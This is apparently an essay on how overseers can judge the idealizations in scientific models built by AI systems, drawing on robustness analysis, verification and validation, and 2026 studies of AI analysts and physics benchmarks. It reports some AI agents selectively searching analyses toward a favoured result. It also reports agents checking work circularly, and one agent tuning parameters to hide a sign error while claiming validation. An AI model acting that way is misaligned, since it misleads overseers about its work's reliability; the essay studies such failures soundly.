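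Butterfield's and Norton's replies suggest asking for results at several values of the idealized quantity, including the real one. For the ball, the system could calculate the drag at the viscosity of air, at ten times that, and at a tenth of it. If the drag levels off as viscosity falls instead of approaching zero, the frictionless model is unsuitable for calculating drag, however small the viscosity is.

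An overseer who agrees with Potochnik might ask for less. Viscosity is needed to calculate the drag on the ball, but a student who only wants to know why the pressure is highest at the front doesn't need it, and adding it would make the explanation harder to follow. When the system can't relax an assumption, Luo and Chua's other procedures may still help, and for the ball a wind tunnel test would quickly provide a check.

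None of this helps with an assumption that nobody has thought to list, such as Kelvin's that solid rock does not flow.

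## Checking an idealization by comparing models that idealize differently

When nobody can relax an assumption, a modeler can build other models that replace it with different assumptions and check whether the result stays the same. This is called *robustness analysis*. Like multiple-models idealization, it uses several models that contradict each other, but its aim is to test one conclusion.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed out that even a flexible model has artificial assumptions, so a result may come from those and not from the biology. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify differently but share a biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that if the models lead to similar results, those results are less likely to come from any one model's simplifications.

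One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He first derived it from two models that calculate the best strategy for a species. Both ignored genetics, so he built a third with a gene that comes in two variants, and the claim still held. Another claim, that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations, did not hold up across models. Levins says it follows from a standard growth equation, but it reverses if outside predators remove a constant fraction p of the population each year. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number of animals the environment can support and r is their growth rate, so faster breeding leads to a larger population.

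### Predators, prey and pesticide

During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic fell sharply. At the port of Fiume, sharks and other predatory fish rose from about 12 percent of the catch in 1914 to 36 percent in 1918. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this in 1926 with two equations for the number of prey, x, and of predators, y:

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − my.

Prey (x) multiply at a rate r, and predators (y) eat them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Predators multiply by eating and die at a rate m. Both populations rise and fall in cycles. Dividing the prey equation by x shows that ln x changes at a rate of r − ay. Since x returns to its starting value after each cycle, y must average r/a over the cycle. By the same reasoning, x averages m/b.

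Suppose fishing or a pesticide kills both species at an extra rate h. This lowers r to r − h and raises m to m + h, so the average number of predators falls but the average number of prey rises. This is the *Volterra principle*. It implies that spraying a crop can increase the number of pests if the spray also kills the insects that eat them.

Volterra's equations include the idealizations that prey would multiply forever without predators and that predators never get full. The first three rows of this table test whether the principle depends on those assumptions. They use r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.001 and m = 0.5 per year, with a pesticide for which h = 0.2.

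| Model | Prey and predators before spraying | Prey and predators after | Prey per predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's equations (averages) | 500 and 10 | 700 and 8 | 50, then 88 |
| The environment supports at most 2,000 prey | 500 and 7.5 | 700 and 4.5 | 67, then 156 |
| The same limit, and each predator's intake levels off (divided by 1 + x/2,000) | 667 and 8.9 | 1,077 and 4.0 | 75, then 268 |
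| The same limit, but the predators live on other food | 500 and 7.5 | 250 and 6.75 | 67, then 37 |

Spraying increases the prey population in each of the first three models, although by different amounts. The endless cycles are not robust, because they die away in the second and third models.

In 2006 Michael Weisberg set out the procedure in steps. The modeler collects a varied group of models and looks for a common result, then looks for the structure that the models share and that produces the result. The modeler can then claim that a real system with this structure will show the same result if nothing else interferes. Finally, the modeler finds out how far the models can change before the claim fails.

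The first three models share a structure in which the predators depend on these prey. The number of predators holds steady only when they catch just enough prey for births to match deaths. If the pesticide kills more predators, they need more prey to keep their numbers steady. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) extended the comparison to other kinds of model, including simulations of individual wolves and sheep.

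The model in the fourth row lacks the structure that the first three share. Its predators live on other food, which supports 7.5 of them and lets them multiply at up to 2 per year. Killing some of them no longer leaves room for more prey, and spraying halves the prey. A farmer deciding whether to spray therefore has to find out what the predators in the field eat, and the agreement of the first three models doesn't help with that.

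### Why should agreement count?

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober asked why agreement among models should count as evidence. If modelers know that one of their models is true, but not which one, then any result all the models share must be true. Roughly the same holds if they know that one is close enough to the truth. But usually they know only that every model is false somewhere, and then the agreement may come from a falsehood the models share.

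Levins called such models "independent lies", but it is hard to say in what sense they are independent, since his method requires them to share something. Räz (2017) argues in *Volterra Principle Generalized* that the predator-prey models behind the Volterra principle are versions of one general model, not several independent ones.

Weisberg replied that agreement between models supports the conditional claim, and observation supplies the rest of the evidence for the conclusion. Ecologists have used such equations to describe real populations, and they can observe whether the predators depend on the prey. This seems to me an accurate description of good practice, but it concedes much of Orzack and Sober's point, because someone who has only the models still has no evidence that the target has the shared structure. Philosophers remain divided on whether robustness analysis can help confirm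 a model's conclusion. Harris, in *Epistemic Value of Independent Lies*, lists Weisberg among those who think it can, and Orzack and Sober among those who disagree.

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that agreement supports a result when it rules out a rival explanation of that result. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny grains from pollen jiggling in water. One possible explanation was that the grains were alive. Brown ruled this out by seeing the same motion in powdered glass, whereas seeing it in grains from another living plant would have done little to test it.

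On this account, the second predator-prey model is useful because it rules out the possibility that prey increase only when they can multiply without limit. Running Volterra's equations again with r = 1.1 would rule out almost nothing. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, questions whether Schupbach's account extends from experiments to models. Brown experimented on real glass, whereas the second model only rules out an explanation of why Volterra's equations give the result, and can't show why the catch at Fiume changed. But it can show whether the idealization is producing the answer, which is often what an overseer judging an idealization needs to know.

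### Ten models that count as one

A calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose an overseer thinks a conclusion is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, every model will give it. If it is false, each model still has a 20 percent chance of giving it because of its idealizations. When one model gives the conclusion, the odds that the conclusion is true rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent.

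If ten models agree and their errors are independent, the odds are 5¹⁰ to 1, or nearly 10 million to 1. But if one false assumption shared by all ten accounts for the whole 20 percent, the models are right or wrong together. The odds then stay at 5 to 1, and the ten models provide no more evidence than one.

Partial sharing weakens the evidence from agreement almost as much. Suppose that when the conclusion is false, there is a 10 percent chance that a shared assumption produces it in every model, and the rest of each model's 20 percent chance of producing it comes from its own idealizations. Two models that agree raise the odds that the conclusion is true to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Ten raise them only to 10 to 1, or 91 percent, and more models cannot raise them further.

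Something similar happens when people average numerical estimates. If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is as good as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones and 150 are worth 1.99.

Variants of Kelvin's calculation would share an error in this way if they all kept his assumption that the Earth's interior is rigid. Models with independent errors can also agree by chance, as his estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun did.

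### Many AI analysts on one dataset

Researchers who analyze the same data often disagree. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players; 20 found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In 2026 several groups ran similar experiments with AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs its own analysis code. Only some of the statistical choices in these experiments are idealizations, such as assuming that a quantity changes linearly, but the experiments are the best evidence so far on how much AI analyses of the same problem differ.

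In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used the soccer data and two other datasets. They combined four language models with five prompts, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the agent to hunt for support. Every agent had to estimate the same specified quantity, so the disagreements did not come from answering different questions. An AI auditor read the full records of all 4,946 runs and judged 3,303 sound.

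The sound runs still disagreed, even about whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that match their ideology better or worse. Both the model and the prompt mattered. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical prompt and the most encouraging one, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs with the most encouraging prompt and 23 percent of those with the neutral one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

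Stated beliefs had a clearer effect in an experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, 2026). They gave agents opposite opinions about a question and told them all to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between agents with opposite opinions was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposite opinions who had analyzed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after the experimenters shuffled the data to destroy any real relationship.

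The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round and drifted apart as the search went on. This may explain the difference from Bertran and colleagues, whose agents didn't have to search through so many models. All the gaps that Miao and colleagues report are between the 137 analyses, out of 160, that an AI reviewer had passed. When three people with advanced statistical training reviewed each of 40 analyses, a majority passed 31. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 models the agent had rejected, so they could not tell how selective the agent had been. They also agreed only weakly about which analyses were sound.

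Agents can disagree without that prompting. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that AI systems could reach different conclusions on the same task and data, and recommended running an analysis many times. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents identical instructions and ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and typically found growth of 6.1 percent a year. The other 60 counted shares and typically found a decline of 4.6 percent a year. Within each group, the estimates barely differed. Both answers can be right because the fund's price had roughly doubled. The agents disagreed because the question didn't specify how to measure volume, which the user could have done in one sentence.

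Other choices depended on which model the agent ran. Of the agents that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87 percent measured market efficiency using the correlation between successive returns, while every agent that ran Claude Opus 4.6 compared the variability of returns over different periods. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to their data, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58 percent of human teams instead calculated the relative change from one period to the next.

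Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared AI with people more directly in *AI “Errors”*. In 158 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tested six hypotheses that 164 human teams had already tested with the same data from a European futures market. The AI results usually varied less, because the runs kept making the same few choices. On the share of trading done for clients, the middle half of the AI estimates spanned 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the human teams.

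On harder questions, the AI estimates also centered on a different value from the human estimates. When Huang and colleagues recalculated everyone's results from a common list of analysis choices, the median trend in market efficiency was +3.5 percent a year for the AI runs and −4.8 percent for the human teams. Someone who saw only the AI runs might have mistaken their narrow spread for precision. The human median is not necessarily right, and Huang and colleagues say that some common human choices probably cause bias. But at least one group's habitual choices were shifting the result, and repeating the AI analysis another 158 times would not have revealed this.

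### What an overseer gains from cheap variants

The study of 164 human teams took about 27 years of work in total. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents cost $1,558, including two rounds of revision. An overseer can now afford to ask for dozens of versions of almost any model, so it is much easier to find out which choices matter.

Sampling many agents to find alternatives is wasteful because most of them rediscover the same options. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) instead had one agent list the possible choices in a published paper and another reject the indefensible ones before anyone saw a result. Other agents then ran the remaining combinations and checked the code. They did this for ten published papers, at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper. Depending on the paper and the outcome, between 0 and 78 percent of the acceptable analyses gave a statistically significant result in the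 published direction. The choices most able to overturn a conclusion were mostly ones the papers had not mentioned.

An overseer can apply the same approach to a scientific model by asking the AI system to list its idealizations, propose a defensible alternative to each, and run the model with each combination. The results can also help detect selective reporting. Miao and colleagues propose an *m-value*, the probability that another plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A very low m-value suggests that somebody searched for the result, or at least used an unusual analysis to get it.

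However, both methods cover only the alternatives that the agents generate. If every agent leaves out the same possibility, the percentage of analyses that agree and the m-value will both look better than they should. Using models from different companies helps somewhat. When Gao and Xiao repeated the trading experiment with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares. An overseer who had used only Codex would have seen almost every agent agree and might never have learned that the answer depends on what "volume" means. There is little reason to expect newer models to be free of such tendencies, though the tendencies may differ.

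Different companies' models also learn from much of the same text, including the same textbooks, so two systems that remember the same textbook derivation are not independent sources. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) warns that its models had probably seen most of the papers they were assessing, along with published criticisms of some of them. It had no way to test whether an agent was analyzing a paper afresh or remembering it.

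Letting the agents read each other's work makes this worse. After Gao and Xiao's agents read the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates within several groups shrank by 80 to 99 percent. But the top reports used different measures of volume. Of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding. Written reviews from other AI systems left the spread almost unchanged. An overseer who wants to treat agreement as evidence should therefore collect the agents' answers before they see one another's work.

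It also helps to have a reason for each variant requested. Suppose fifty predator-prey models differ in how the prey multiply, but in all of them the predators starve without those prey. All fifty will predict that the farmer's spraying makes the pests worse. One model in which the predators have something else to eat would be more useful than another fifty like these.

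## Whether a bad idealization is a different kind of error from an algebra mistake

An overseer could skip the work of relaxing assumptions and building rival models if a careful check of the derivation were enough to rule out bad idealizations. Computers are now very good at checking derivations. Whether such a check could be enough depends on how a bad idealization differs from an *execution error*, an error in working out what the assumptions imply, such as a wrong sign or a coding mistake.

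### The argument that they differ

A grain of sand sinking through still water soon reaches a steady speed, at which the drag on it balances its weight minus its buoyancy. In 1851 George Stokes calculated the drag on a slow sphere by neglecting the water's inertia. He got 6πμrv, where μ is the viscosity of the water, r the sphere's radius and v its speed. The weight minus the buoyancy is (4/3)πr³Δρg, where Δρ is the difference in density between sphere and water. Setting the two equal gives

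v = 2Δρgr²/(9μ).

Stokes' law, which neglects the water's inertia, predicts that a quartz grain 0.05 mm across sinks in water at 2.2 millimeters per second, which is about 2 percent too high. For a steel ball 1 cm across, it predicts about 370 meters per second, but a real ball of that size sinks at about 1.4 meters per second. The algebra is the same and correct in both cases. The prediction for the ball is wrong because the water's inertia, which hardly affects the grain, causes nearly all the drag on the ball.

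Now suppose a modeler writes the diameter where the radius belongs. The formula then gives a speed four times too high for any sphere. The case for treating this as a different kind of error has three premises:

1. An execution error breaks the link between the assumptions and the conclusion, while a bad idealization leaves it intact. The formula with the diameter doesn't follow from Stokes's assumptions. The correct formula does, even when someone applies it to a steel ball.
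2. Someone who knows nothing about the target can find an execution error. A bad idealization concerns the link between the assumptions and the target, so finding it takes some knowledge of the target.
3. An execution error is wrong for every purpose, while a bad idealization is wrong only relative to one. An error of 2 percent is fine for estimating how fast a pond clears, but not for measuring viscosity to within half a percent.

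Checking the derivation alone cannot establish that an idealization is good. The calculations for the grain and the ball use the same derivation, so such a check must produce the same result for both, even though neglecting inertia is a good idealization for one and a terrible one for the other. Likewise, Kelvin's formula works for most of the ocean floor but not for the age of the Earth.

### Verification and validation

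Engineers who build simulations divide their checks in much the same way. *Verification* is checking that the code solves its equations correctly, and *validation* is checking that the equations are good enough for the job. In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) calls these "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations," and considers them as distinct as mathematics and physics. His example is a code that treats air as incompressible. It will give wrong results for a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at 20 times the speed of sound, but the code is not at fault.

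A tester can verify a program without knowing anything about the target. To check a program that calculates how heat spreads, for example, the tester can make up a temperature pattern, substitute it into the heat equation, and add whatever heat source makes the pattern an exact solution. The program should then reproduce the pattern, with an error that shrinks at the expected rate as the grid gets finer. For many programs, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. The made-up pattern doesn't have to resemble the temperature of any real object.

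The standard definitions also fit the third premise. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) defines validation relative to the model's intended uses, but its definition of verification doesn't mention uses. Roache goes further and says that nobody can validate a code, only a calculation or range of calculations made with it.

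### Faulty plans and faulty execution

The psychologist James Reason drew a similar line for human error in general, quoted in *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*. In a *slip* or *lapse*, the plan is fine but the person doesn't carry it out as intended, as when Reason, distracted by a howling cat while making tea, spooned cat food into the teapot. A *mistake* is a plan that can't achieve its goal even though the person carries it out exactly. Reason adds that mistakes are harder to detect, and that people may still argue about them afterwards.

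A bad idealization is usually a mistake in Reason's sense, but his categories depend on what the person intended, while those above depend on what is wrong with the work, so the two don't always match. A student who has learned the wrong product rule and applies it carefully is making a mistake in Reason's sense, but it is still an execution error because the answer doesn't follow from the assumptions. An engineer who absent-mindedly copies the drag formula for slow spheres instead of the one for fast spheres has made a slip, even though the algebra is correct and the error is in the physics.

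Ford, Gillard and Pugh (2019) met this problem in *Creating a Taxonomy of Mathematical Errors for Undergraduate Mathematics* when they applied Reason's scheme to students' work. Because a marker often can't tell from a written solution why the student went wrong, Ford and colleagues sorted errors mainly by what is visible on the page. An overseer of an AI system should probably do the same, since it is easier to establish that a conclusion doesn't follow than what the system was trying to do.

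### What a computer-checked proof certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When its core program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. According to Lean's reference manual, this check is meaningful only if the formal statement means what people intended.

Someone could use Lean to prove that *if* the drag on a sphere is 6πμrv and the forces balance, then the sphere sinks at 2Δρgr²/(9μ). The theorem is true even for steel balls, because a steel ball would sink at 370 meters per second if the drag on it were that small. The proof rules out an error in deriving the formula, but it provides no evidence about the drag on a steel ball.

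Formal proof does force people to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave out. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) reports that translating scientific derivations into Lean sometimes revealed hidden assumptions, such as that a denominator is not zero. In the sinking formula, Lean would probably require the modeler to state that the viscosity isn't zero. It would not require the modeler to state that inertia is negligible unless the proof started from the full equations of fluid motion, because Stokes's drag law already assumes negligible inertia.

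### Five hard cases

The three premises are too neat. Some errors fit neither category, and a few can change category depending on what the modeler claims.

Replacing sin θ with θ drops the higher-order terms of a series and makes a pendulum's calculated period slightly too short. A modeler can calculate the error without measuring a pendulum, which seems to contradict the second premise. Roache discusses a similar case, in which a simplified flow code agrees with a fuller one, and suggests calling this "justification." It isn't verification, because the simplified code already solved its own equations correctly, and it isn't validation, because nobody has compared either code with an experiment. A term dropped on purpose is therefore an approximation, and mathematics can show how much dropping it changes the solution. The overseer still has to know how far the real pendulum swings, how much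 error is acceptable, and whether the fuller equation describes the pendulum well.

A dropped term can also be an execution error. A pendulum of length L rises by L(1 − cos θ) when it swings to an angle θ from vertical. Someone who replaces cos θ with 1 because the angle is small will conclude that the pendulum doesn't rise, so gravity never pulls it back and it never swings. The two 1s cancel, so the height depends entirely on the dropped term, θ²/2, and a reader can find the error without knowing anything about pendulums.

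Suppose a model of the sinking grain assumes in one place that water has no viscosity and in another that its viscosity is 0.001 pascal-seconds. Contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion, so a modeler could validly derive any sinking speed, and Lean would accept the proof. The contradiction is neither an execution error, since every step follows, nor an idealization, since no system, even an imaginary one, could satisfy both assumptions. But an overseer can find it without knowing the target, so it is another exception to the second premise.

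Some modeling assumptions only appear to contradict each other. Geophysicists who simulate convection in the mantle often treat hot and cold rock as equally dense, except when they calculate weight. Rock that is 1,000 °C hotter is about 3 percent less dense. This difference hardly affects how much mass flows past a point, but without it the hot rock would not rise. The assumptions are consistent once the modeler states that the difference is neglected in the mass flow but kept in the weight.

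A student who has never learned the limits of Stokes's law might use it for the steel ball. The error is a false belief about the target, like Kelvin's belief that the Earth's interior was rigid. It isn't an idealization, because the student believes the assumption, and it isn't an execution error, because the algebra is right. A modeler who knew the law's limits and ignored them could write the same page, but that would be a bad idealization.

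The overseer could catch this error without a measurement. At 370 meters per second, the ball's Reynolds number would be 3.7 million, and Stokes's law holds only when that number is well below 1. But the overseer has to know where the law applies, which checking the algebra wouldn't reveal.

An unstated idealization can look like an execution error. Stokes's formula for a sinking sphere assumes that the water extends forever in every direction. In a tube ten times as wide as the sphere, the walls slow it by about a fifth. Suppose a modeler uses the formula for such a tube and never mentions the walls. A reviewer who starts from the full equations for water in a tube will find that the answer doesn't follow from what the modeler wrote. Once somebody adds the missing assumption, the derivation is sound and the fault is a bad idealization that the modeler also failed to report. The first premise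 therefore holds only after someone has written down all the assumptions. Checking the derivation can help uncover a missing assumption, but it can't show whether that assumption is acceptable.

A user asks how fast sand settles in water that is 10 percent sand by volume, and an AI system solves a simpler problem by calculating the speed of a single grain. Crowded grains sink about 40 percent more slowly, partly because they push water upward as they fall. If the system says it is treating each grain as if it were alone, this is an idealization, and a bad one for most purposes. If the user supplied equations for crowded grains and the system presents the single-grain speed as their solution, this is an execution error, because the answer doesn't follow from the user's assumptions. Ford and colleagues list a similar error in proofs, where a student proves a general claim only for special cases.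 If the system says it could solve only the easier problem, the answer is incomplete but contains neither kind of error.

The third premise has exceptions too. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, give this as an example of a software error. The battery counted time in tenths of a second, and its stored value for a tenth was too small by about one part in a million. After an hour the clock was off by about 0.003 seconds, which was harmless. After about 100 hours it was off by a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometer. Rounding is an approximation, and it has a tolerance just as an idealization does. The premise does hold for a wrong sign, which is an error even if the term is too small to matter.

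None of these cases undermines the conclusion. They show that checking a derivation can expose some bad assumptions, or at least make them explicit, but it still can't show that the remaining ones are good.

### Is the line only one of degree?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that nobody can test a scientific hypothesis by itself. To predict anything, a physicist has to combine it with many others, and a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. They later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan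 doesn't exist and the fault was in Newton's theory.

A computer model relies on algebra, code and a grid as well as assumptions about the world, so a failed prediction could be due to any of them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further than Duhem, holding that people could revise even logic and mathematics to fit experience. In his view, beliefs differ only in how reluctant people are to give them up. An algebra mistake and a bad idealization would then differ only in degree.

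I don't think Duhem's argument supports the claim that a bad idealization and an algebra mistake are the same kind of error. It concerns how to locate a fault, and two faults can be different even when their symptoms are the same. A doctor who can't tell which of two infections is causing a fever has no reason to think they are the same infection. Duhem's argument also depends on the distinction. A failed prediction counts against a group of hypotheses only if it follows from them, so if someone made an algebra mistake in deriving it, the failure may show nothing about the hypotheses.

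People can also check the algebra before they have any data. Once they have checked it thoroughly, blaming it for a failed prediction is still logically possible but seldom reasonable. Laudan makes the general point in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, where he argues that arguments like Duhem's rest on confusing what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Duhem's problem remains serious for the idealizations themselves, because if ten of them went into a failed prediction, correct algebra doesn't show which one to blame.

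The philosopher Eric Winsberg has a better objection, discussed in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Modelers sometimes choose equations because the equations' flaws cancel errors in the method used to solve them. In such cases, it is hard to say what it would mean to verify the model separately.

Suppose a modeler is forecasting how a patch of dye drifts down a river at 0.1 meters per second, and leaves mixing out of the equation. The patch should then keep its shape, but a common way of solving the equation on a grid smears it out, as if the water had a mixing coefficient of about half the speed times the grid spacing. With a spacing of 10 meters, that is 0.5 square meters per second. If the river really mixes at about that rate, the forecast will be good. A reviewer doing ordinary verification would ask for a finer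 grid, but a spacing of 1 meter cuts the smearing to a tenth and makes the forecast worse.

The dye model still contains two separate faults, a missing process and an inexact solution, and the modeler can say how large each one is. But the overseer can't judge either fault alone, because fixing only one would make the model worse. In a large model with many adjusted parts, perhaps nobody can separate such faults. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) argues that adjusting a complex simulation until it works tends to break down the boundaries between its parts, and that this is partly unavoidable.

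Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that the answer depends on the field. They think Winsberg is right about many simulations but point out that aerospace engineers, among others, increasingly use formal methods that verify software without using data. In a 2017 survey of people who build or use simulations, 21 percent named formal methods as their usual way of verifying a model, while 36 percent named trial and error. An AI system that writes a short model from scratch should be closer to the aerospace case, at least until it starts adjusting the model to match known results.

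### How PRL-Bench sorts errors

Researchers who grade AI systems don't always separate bad idealizations from algebra mistakes in the same way, so the argument affects how to read their evidence. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 recent theoretical and computational papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks for *PRL-BENCH*. They gave the tasks to six models current in April 2026, each with a tool for running code but no web search. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers and assigned one main error type to each part that a model got wrong.

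| PRL-Bench category | What it includes | Typical share of errors | Where it falls in the argument above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic or conceptual | An inappropriate theoretical model or formula, or misused boundary conditions | 45–55% | Bad idealizations and false beliefs about the physics |
| Derivation | Invalid steps, invented formulas and unjustified assumptions | 8–13% | Execution errors mixed with bad idealizations |
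| Calculation | Algebraic and numerical mistakes | 20–30% | Execution errors |
| Incomplete | Missing or partial answers | Most of the rest | Usually neither |

The shares are for most of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with 64 percent of its errors in the incomplete category.

The first row, which holds about half of the models' errors, can't be taken as a count of bad idealizations. A model that picks the wrong formula because it doesn't know the right one hasn't idealized anything, and Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to a lack of knowledge. Some bad idealizations are probably in the derivation category instead, where an unjustified assumption counts as the same type of error as an invalid step. Zhang and colleagues sort errors partly by their likely causes, as Reason does. That is reasonable for improving the models, but it doesn't show how many of the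 errors a check of the derivation could have caught.

The grading also leaves little room to consider what a simplification is for. Each task has a single reference answer, and GPT-5 had to grade only against that answer and the scoring criteria. If an AI model made a different but defensible simplification and got a different number, GPT-5 would have to mark the number wrong. Zhang and colleagues wanted answers they could check objectively, and they acknowledge that this makes the tasks less open-ended than real research.

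The steel ball would be hard to place in this scheme, because two labels fit it and GPT-5 has to pick one. A grader could call 370 meters per second a conceptual error, because Stokes's law is the wrong formula for the ball, or a derivation error, because nothing justified neglecting the water's inertia.

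## How current AI systems choose their idealizations

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI systems make bad idealizations. But in 2026 several groups tested AI systems on physics problems and examined why they failed. Some failures came from simplifying the wrong thing. The systems did much worse when the researchers left more of the modeling to them.

### Research tasks with no method given

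The *FrontierPhysics* benchmark (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) leaves almost all of the modeling to the AI. It came out in November and has 56 tasks, which 42 physicists built from their own research. The instructions resemble what a supervisor might tell a student at the start of a project, and they don't name a method. An agent gets up to ten hours to choose an approach, do the calculations and write a paper. A program then checks the numbers, and a second AI system checks the paper and the agent's working against the task author's criteria. An attempt passes only if the numbers are right and it meets every criterion the author marked as essential.

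Each of 22 models attempted every task three times, for 168 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46. It got the numbers right in 77 attempts, so 31 of those failed because of something else the author considered essential to the science.

The task authors then read all 168 attempts by another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and physicists on the project team checked their reports. They tagged the 143 attempts that had failed, often with several tags each. Weak rigor appeared in 48 percent, missing physical intuition in 34 percent, poor use of the literature in 27 percent and failure to follow the instructions in 26 percent. Based on a count of the published tags, mistakes in the physics itself appeared in about 16 percent, and mistakes in coding or using tools in about 4 percent. The experts also decided that nine of the 143 should have passed.

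The experts mostly use "missing intuition" to mean that an agent knew the relevant physics but didn't see what was important. One task involved a chain of Rydberg atoms, which have an electron in a very high energy level. That state decays, and a physicist in the field would list the decay among the sources of error, but one attempt left it out. Suppose the state lasts 100 microseconds on average and the experiment takes 2 microseconds. A single excited atom then has a 2 percent chance of decaying, which may be negligible, but with 20 excited atoms the chance that at least one decays is 33 percent.

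Leaving decay out of the error analysis amounts to setting its rate to zero. Kelvin at least considered the Earth's internal heating before leaving it out, but the experts complained that the agent hadn't considered decay at all.

Weak rigor often meant that a program failed on unusual inputs. It also included *circular self-verification*, in which an agent's check depends on the assumption it should be testing. In one quantum computing task, all three attempts used a different circuit model from the one required, and the agents then relied on their own assumptions to check their work. In a chemistry task, an agent checked its results with the same model that had produced them.

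Such a check can look impressive without testing the idealization. Suppose an agent uses Kelvin's formula to get an age of 98 million years for the Earth, then simulates the cooling block to confirm it. The simulation agrees to three digits, but it also assumes that rock doesn't flow, so it would agree even if that assumption were wrong. A useful check, such as Kelvin's own heat budget for the whole planet, would come out differently if the rock flowed.

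Several other attempts seem to have failed because of a bad choice about what to simplify, but the experts gave them quite different tags.

| Task | What the agents did | Experts' tags |
|---|---|---|
| Design a trap that holds charged atoms in an electric field | One attempt used a formula for electrodes without gaps, although the trap had a slit | Intuition, rigor, incoherent reasoning |
| Model electrons confined to a small region of graphene | All three attempts ignored how electrons in the material weaken the confining field | Physics mistake, rigor |
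| Explain waves in a twisted slinky | The agents treated the spring as a whole instead of looking at its coils, so they couldn't explain how sideways motion and twisting affect each other | Intuition, literature |
| Develop a theory of learning in deep neural networks | The agents did the mathematics correctly but didn't recognize that their theory needed a simplifying assumption | Instructions, literature, sometimes intuition or physics |

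The agents in the last row had the opposite problem from the others, because they failed to make an idealization that they needed.

The tags also cover many failures unrelated to idealization. The experts tagged one program for weak rigor because it reported a precise distance scale even when the data contained no signal. They gave the same tag to three attempts at a polymer problem in which the agents kept an incorrect sign rule, which is an execution error, then adjusted other parameters to compensate and claimed to have validated the result. So neither the 48 percent nor the 34 percent figure estimates how often GPT-6 Astra idealizes badly.

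### Invented worlds

When an agent makes a false assumption in a research task, it can be hard to tell whether the agent had evidence against it. This is easier in an invented world, where the researchers know the true laws and have a record of everything the agent observed. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 such worlds, built as computer simulations. An agent releases particles, watches how they move, and has up to 16 rounds of experiments to work out the laws, which it is told may differ from those of our universe. It then submits an explanation and a program that predicts the motion, and passes only if both are good.

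The study dates from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, passed half of the worlds at least once in five runs, but only about a quarter of its individual runs passed.

In one world, 30 fixed particles attract or repel whatever the agent releases. The particles belong to three hidden types, two that attract (strengths +1 and +3) and one that repels (−2). Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried this world five times. All ten runs failed, and in each one the agent had assumed that every particle had the same strength.

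That assumption works well from a distance. If the three types are equally common, the 30 particles together pull a distant probe about as hard as 30 particles of strength 2/3 would. But a probe right next to a repelling particle would fly away from it instead of falling toward it. According to Wiemann and colleagues, neither model released a probe close to a single isolated particle.

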